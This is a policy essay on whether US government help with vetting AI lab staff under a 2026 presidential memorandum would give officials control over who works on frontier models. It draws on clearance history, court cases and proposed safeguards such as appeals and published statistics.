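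A lab can take family ties into account without holding them against employees. It could brief employees privately on how foreign intelligence services use relatives, and promise that nobody will lose their job for reporting a threat. If it removed people from projects for having family in China, an engineer whose parents were visited by the security services would have good reason not to report it. Requiring two people to approve any copying of model weights would also help her, because she could truthfully say that she can't copy them alone.

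## If government helps to vet lab staff, how much control does it gain?

A lab can limit what its employees copy, but it lacks the government's intelligence files, which might show that one of them works for a foreign state. In June 2026 President Trump told agencies to work with AI companies on security, possibly including staff vetting. Companies may decline, but a lab that accepts and then receives a secret warning about an engineer will find the warning hard to ignore. Officials could therefore end up deciding who does the lab's most sensitive work without giving an order.

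### What Trump offered

The offer to help vet staff is in section 4(c) of the White House's June memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (NSPM-11, 2026). Trump gave the secretaries of war and energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to help secure the most advanced American AI. The partnerships "may include" six kinds of help, among them sharing threat intelligence, securing data centres and "assisting with personnel vetting".

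The four officials therefore had to develop partnerships, but they could leave vetting out. Trump did not specify whose names a company could submit, which files officials would search or what they would tell the company. He also ordered a classified annex, due within 90 days, which may contain such details. The White House's public fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, mentions the partnerships but not vetting.

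Trump addressed the memorandum to 15 officials, including the FBI director, but did not put the FBI in charge of the partnerships. Defense One's *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that he had told the FBI and ODNI to build "deep, proactive" relationships with AI companies. That phrase comes from a passage about getting the newest models to national security staff quickly, not about vetting. The FBI would probably still do some of the checking, because it holds many of the government's files on people inside the United States. The NCSC could take part through the Director of National Intelligence, and the Pentagon's counterintelligence agency, DCSA, already investigates most people who apply for federal clearances.

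### What followed the October deadline

The 120 days ended on 3 October 2026. By 8 December no agency had publicly announced that it was vetting staff for an AI lab. Officials were more open about other kinds of help. In September the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published an advisory about Chinese companies that distil American models. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the NSA was already forming partnerships with leading AI companies, so some of this work would have continued without the memorandum.

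On 8 December the NSA said foreign intelligence services were "actively targeting" the labs' "models, research, and people" (Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). The agency said it was working with the labs on defence, but did not say whether it was checking their employees.

The White House also signed an accord with six AI companies at the end of September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Background checks are not among the commitments made public. But *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies are due to settle their control standards in January, and a standard for who may alter a model could easily include a standard for vetting that person. Open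 Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House has considered giving the accord legal force. If it did so after the companies had agreed to vetting, they could no longer withdraw.

In October Trump chose Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead his AI task force, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Clayton is also one of the four officials responsible for the partnerships. An executive who turned down Clayton's help with vetting would still have to deal with him over the accord.

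The most direct attempt to control staff has come from the NSA. In early December, Reuters reported that the agency was considering a rule that people in the AI industry must hold US security clearances to do sensitive cryptography research. This came after AI models had become much better at finding weaknesses in encryption. Two anonymous sources said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused such research at the NSA's request, according to *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), the version of the report carried by Geo News. Reuters could not establish whether the rule would be a formal requirement or who would enforce it.

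A clearance rule would give officials far more power than the partnerships in NSPM-11 do. The government would decide who could do the research, and most foreigners would be ineligible. One source said some non-American cryptographers might lose access to their own work. Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, told Reuters the effort would fail because foreign companies would do the research instead. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, defended the government's right to decide "who sees what when" in this field, though he called encryption a special case.

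VandeHei (2026) wrote in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that it was unclear whether every lab had complied with the request to pause, and the NSA denied that it was slowing technology down, according to The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026). If Reuters' sources are right, though, three of the world's leading AI companies stopped a line of research because an intelligence agency asked them to. They may have agreed that the work was dangerous, but a lab that gives up research on request is unlikely to insist on keeping one engineer whom the same agency distrusts.

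### From a name to a recommendation

Trump left the vetting procedure open. Just Security proposes that officials send only a recommendation, for example about an engineer who is about to get access to model weights.

The lab sends officials the engineer's name, date of birth, passport details and proposed role. An analyst searches intelligence reports, visa records and old investigations. For most people this search would turn up nothing, but the analyst finds a report that someone with her name met a Chinese intelligence officer in 2023. The analyst can't tell whether it was her. To protect the source, officials tell the lab only that they advise against giving her access.

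If the FBI advised a lab not to employ a researcher, the lab's managers would be free to overrule the advice, but they would have no evidence to counter it and would take the blame if she later stole the model's weights. Most managers would follow the advice, which would give the FBI an effective veto.

Officials would find it much harder to control the lab if they gave reasons for their objections. Suppose they object to four of the 200 people with the most sensitive access, and one of the four is a recruited agent. The lab will probably exclude all four if it isn't told why. If it learned that the other three objections were about a common name, a visiting post the employee had already declared, and a brother's job, it could check those facts and perhaps keep all three people.

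The lab would also be giving the government a list of who can reach its most valuable secrets, which a foreign intelligence service would want. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people. American officials suspected China.

Faster checks may tempt officials and labs to vet more people. DCSA said in June that AI was cutting background checks from months to hours (DiMolfetta, 2026). An official said the agency wanted AI to make "little tiny decisions" and then pass the result to a human. A human who sees only a summary might miss a mistake in one of those small decisions, such as a match with the wrong person.

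### Who can appeal or refuse

Employees of defence contractors have more protection than the engineer in this example would.

| | Contractor's employee who needs a clearance | Lab employee vetted through an informal partnership |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The government | The lab, on the government's advice |
| Reasons | A written statement, as detailed as security allows | None, unless officials choose to give them |
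| Appeal | A hearing before an administrative judge, then an appeal board | NSPM-11 provides none |
| What refusing the check costs | Access to classified work | Whatever the lab decides, perhaps the job |

NSPM-11 states that it creates no rights enforceable against the government. The engineer could still sue the lab for discrimination, and Title VII's security exception would probably not protect the lab. But the lab could not tell the court what the advice was based on, and the government could refuse to reveal it by claiming it was a state secret.

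Suing the government would be difficult too. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court rejected a suit against officials who had urged social media companies to remove posts, because the plaintiffs had not shown that the officials caused the removals they complained of. The engineer would face the same difficulty if the lab insisted it had made its own decision. She would have a better chance if she could prove officials had threatened the lab over something she said. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the court held that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing speech on the government's behalf.

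A lab can refuse to take part, and section 4(c) contains no penalty for refusing. Elsewhere in NSPM-11, Trump told agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Those policies are about how agencies adopt and control AI, so declining the government's help with vetting would not obviously violate them.

But officials have other ways to hurt a lab, such as the export controls they used against Anthropic in June. Fortune (2026) reported that the White House has also refused to publish the framework for its voluntary model-testing programme. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that "we can't have secret, voluntary rules" for such important technology. A lab that declined vetting would not know whether its next model would get a slower review, so its managers could worry even if officials never threatened a delay.

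Labs also have some bargaining power. Vinh Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, points out that the government depends on AI systems it did not design and cannot replicate. The NSA wants access to "all" AI models, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). A lab could agree to cooperate only if its staff are treated fairly. A lab the government relies on could probably win such terms more easily than a startup.

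### Lessons from security clearances

For decades, American officials have decided whether scientists and private engineers may work with secrets. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist, helped found what became NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. In 1950 he lost his clearance after the FBI alleged that he had belonged to the Communist Party in the 1930s, which he denied. The government never charged him with spying. It kept him in the country for five years, then let him go to China, where he led the missile programme. China would surely have built missiles without him, but probably later.

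J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bomb, lost his security clearance in 1954. Security officers had some reason for concern, because he had given them a false story about an approach on behalf of the Soviet Union. He had also made powerful enemies by opposing a rapid programme to build the hydrogen bomb. The FBI listened to his conversations with his lawyers and passed reports of them to the head of the Atomic Energy Commission, who wanted him out. The board that heard his case found him loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. In 2022, 55 years after his death, the Department of Energy cancelled the decision because the commission had broken its own rules.

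William Greene's situation was closer to that of an engineer at an AI lab. He was general manager of a private company that made military equipment. In 1953 the navy withdrew his access to secrets over alleged communist associations, and the company dismissed him. He could not find work in aeronautics and became a draughtsman on about a quarter of his old salary. The boards that reviewed his case relied on statements from people he was not allowed to question.

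In *Greene v. McElroy* (1959) the Supreme Court ruled for Greene. It held that neither Congress nor the president had clearly authorised officials to take away someone's livelihood in this way, but did not decide whether the procedure was constitutional. The next year President Eisenhower issued an order giving contractors' employees a right to written reasons and a hearing, with exceptions for secret sources. Today's appeal system grew out of that order.

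A lab employee could cite *Greene* to argue that a passing reference to "personnel vetting" does not authorise this either. The government's lawyers would reply that the navy itself withdrew Greene's access, whereas a lab decides for itself whether to follow advice. If officials help less formally, they might therefore avoid the protections that Greene won.

The courts have since become more reluctant to question clearance decisions. Thomas Egan, a labourer at a submarine base, lost his job after the navy denied him a clearance over his criminal record and past drinking. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) the Supreme Court held that a federal appeals board could not review the merits of the navy's decision unless Congress authorised it to. The board could check only whether the navy had followed proper procedure. Since then judges have seldom examined the reasons for a denial, although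 some constitutional claims can still proceed. *Egan* doesn't directly cover advice to a private company, but the government would surely cite it.

### What the government can offer

David Feith, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, argued for government help in testimony to the House Intelligence Committee. In *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, he said that labs face hostile states with "capabilities and intelligence that no private company can match". If an American agency intercepts a message in which a Chinese officer discusses a recruit at a lab, the lab can't learn this from a background check, however much it spends.

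Feith proposed a lasting security "compact" in which the government would give labs classified warnings, help with investigations and vetting, and quick coordination when something went wrong. In return, labs would meet "serious standards" for privileged access, monitoring, outside suppliers and incident response. He wanted security staff to consider conduct, undisclosed affiliations and unusual activity, but he did not list nationality. He also wanted them to protect civil liberties and openness.

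He also suggested a less demanding arrangement for young companies whose technology has become important. They would get a named counterintelligence contact, advice on insider threats and voluntary security assessments, and would take on stronger duties only if they later received classified information or sensitive contracts. This would limit the burden on small firms, but it shows how voluntary help can lead to obligations.

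Feith cited Linwei Ding's espionage conviction, which the judge has since overturned, as a warning, but Google caught Ding. The argument for government help rests more on cases like Yanjun Xu's, which the FBI uncovered.

Government vetting could also be fairer than what labs do now. If an agency with better information found nothing against a particular Chinese applicant, a manager worried by general warnings would have a good reason to hire that person. That benefit depends on officials judging each applicant individually. If they objected to anyone with family in China, vetting would only make a nationality filter look more authoritative.

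### How vetting could be turned against critics

The government has already used clearances to put pressure on a technology company. In April 2025 Trump revoked the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former head of CISA who had contradicted his claims about fraud in the 2020 election. He also ordered agencies to suspend clearances at organisations linked to Krebs, including his employer, the cybersecurity company SentinelOne. Krebs resigned about a week later. SentinelOne said fewer than ten of its employees held clearances, so the suspension could do it little harm. A lab that needed government approval for the 200 people who run its most advanced models would be far more vulnerable.

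Feith himself worked on technology at Trump's National Security Council until April 2025. News organisations reported that he and several colleagues lost their jobs after the activist Laura Loomer urged Trump to remove officials she considered disloyal. This shows that people in Washington can confuse political loyalty with security, though it doesn't mean that officials would abuse vetting at AI labs.

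Courts can sometimes intervene. In December 2025 a federal judge issued a preliminary order blocking Trump's revocation of the security clearance held by Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers. But Zaid knew about the revocation because Trump had named him in a public memorandum. A researcher who learns only that a lab has chosen another candidate would not know of any government involvement to challenge.

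Whistleblowers inside labs would be especially vulnerable. Federal law forbids officials to revoke a clearance in retaliation for lawful whistleblowing, but advice to a company about unclassified work may fall outside that protection. A lab manager who wanted to get rid of a critic could also abuse the system by submitting the critic's name for vetting, waiting for an objection and blaming the government.

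Filling a lab with supporters of one political faction would be much harder. Officials who only advise against people can't make a lab hire anyone, and its managers would notice if they kept losing good candidates for no apparent reason. But small biases add up. If a fifth of the staff in 200 sensitive jobs leave each year, officials will have approved the people in about two-thirds of those jobs after five years, even if nobody vets the existing staff. Applicants would also learn which opinions seemed to cause trouble, and some would keep quiet or work elsewhere.

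This risk is greater at an AI lab than at most companies because a few employees can change how a model behaves for millions of users. A government that controlled who held those jobs could influence the model without issuing a public instruction. The danger exists whichever party is in power, since a later president would inherit the same arrangement.

### Which safeguards would help

Written standards would make it harder for officials to object to someone because of their opinions. The rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs such as anthrax are a useful model. The FBI checks each person who needs access against disqualifications set out in law, including serious criminal convictions, and people who fail can ask for a review. But officials need much more discretion to judge a suspected spy, who usually has no convictions. Written standards can also be unjust. From 1953, federal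 security rules counted homosexuality as a risk, partly because officials feared blackmail, and no president forbade this discrimination in clearance decisions until 1995.

An appeal would do more for someone like the engineer with the common name. She should at least learn that officials have objected and get a summary of the reason. An independent person with a security clearance should see the whole file. In some immigration cases, Britain and Canada use security-cleared "special advocates" to challenge secret evidence on behalf of people who aren't allowed to see it. The advocates usually can't discuss the evidence with the person they represent, so they may miss an innocent explanation that only that person could give. An appeal also has to be quick, because a lab won't hold a job open for a year.

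Labs that use graduated access could limit vetting to a short list of jobs, which would protect most employees. This would not prevent political control, because the listed jobs would be the ones with the most influence over the models. For those jobs, the lab should promise in advance that an official's objection can change an employee's access but never, by itself, lead to dismissal. Officials would then have less power over the employee's livelihood, and the lab could keep the employee on other work during an appeal.

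Outside auditors could examine a sample of cases to see whether officials object unusually often to critics or to people from particular countries. Auditors hired by labs under the White House accord could examine the lab's decisions, but would need clearances and the government's permission to see government files. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit those auditors, though her firm sells such audits and would benefit from stricter rules. The government's own watchdogs have weakened. In January 2025 Trump dismissed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, leaving it too few members to function fully.

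The easiest safeguard would be for the government to publish yearly counts of the lab employees it had checked, the employees it had objected to and the objections that reviewers had overturned on appeal. ODNI has published the number of people with security clearances, about four million, without exposing secrets. If reviewers overturned half of the objections that employees appealed, labs would know not to treat an objection as proof against an employee. A small lab might have to combine its figures with those of other labs so that nobody could identify an employee. A sudden rise in objections after a lab had quarrelled with the White House would give Congress a reason to ask why, although the counts themselves would not reveal officials' reasons.
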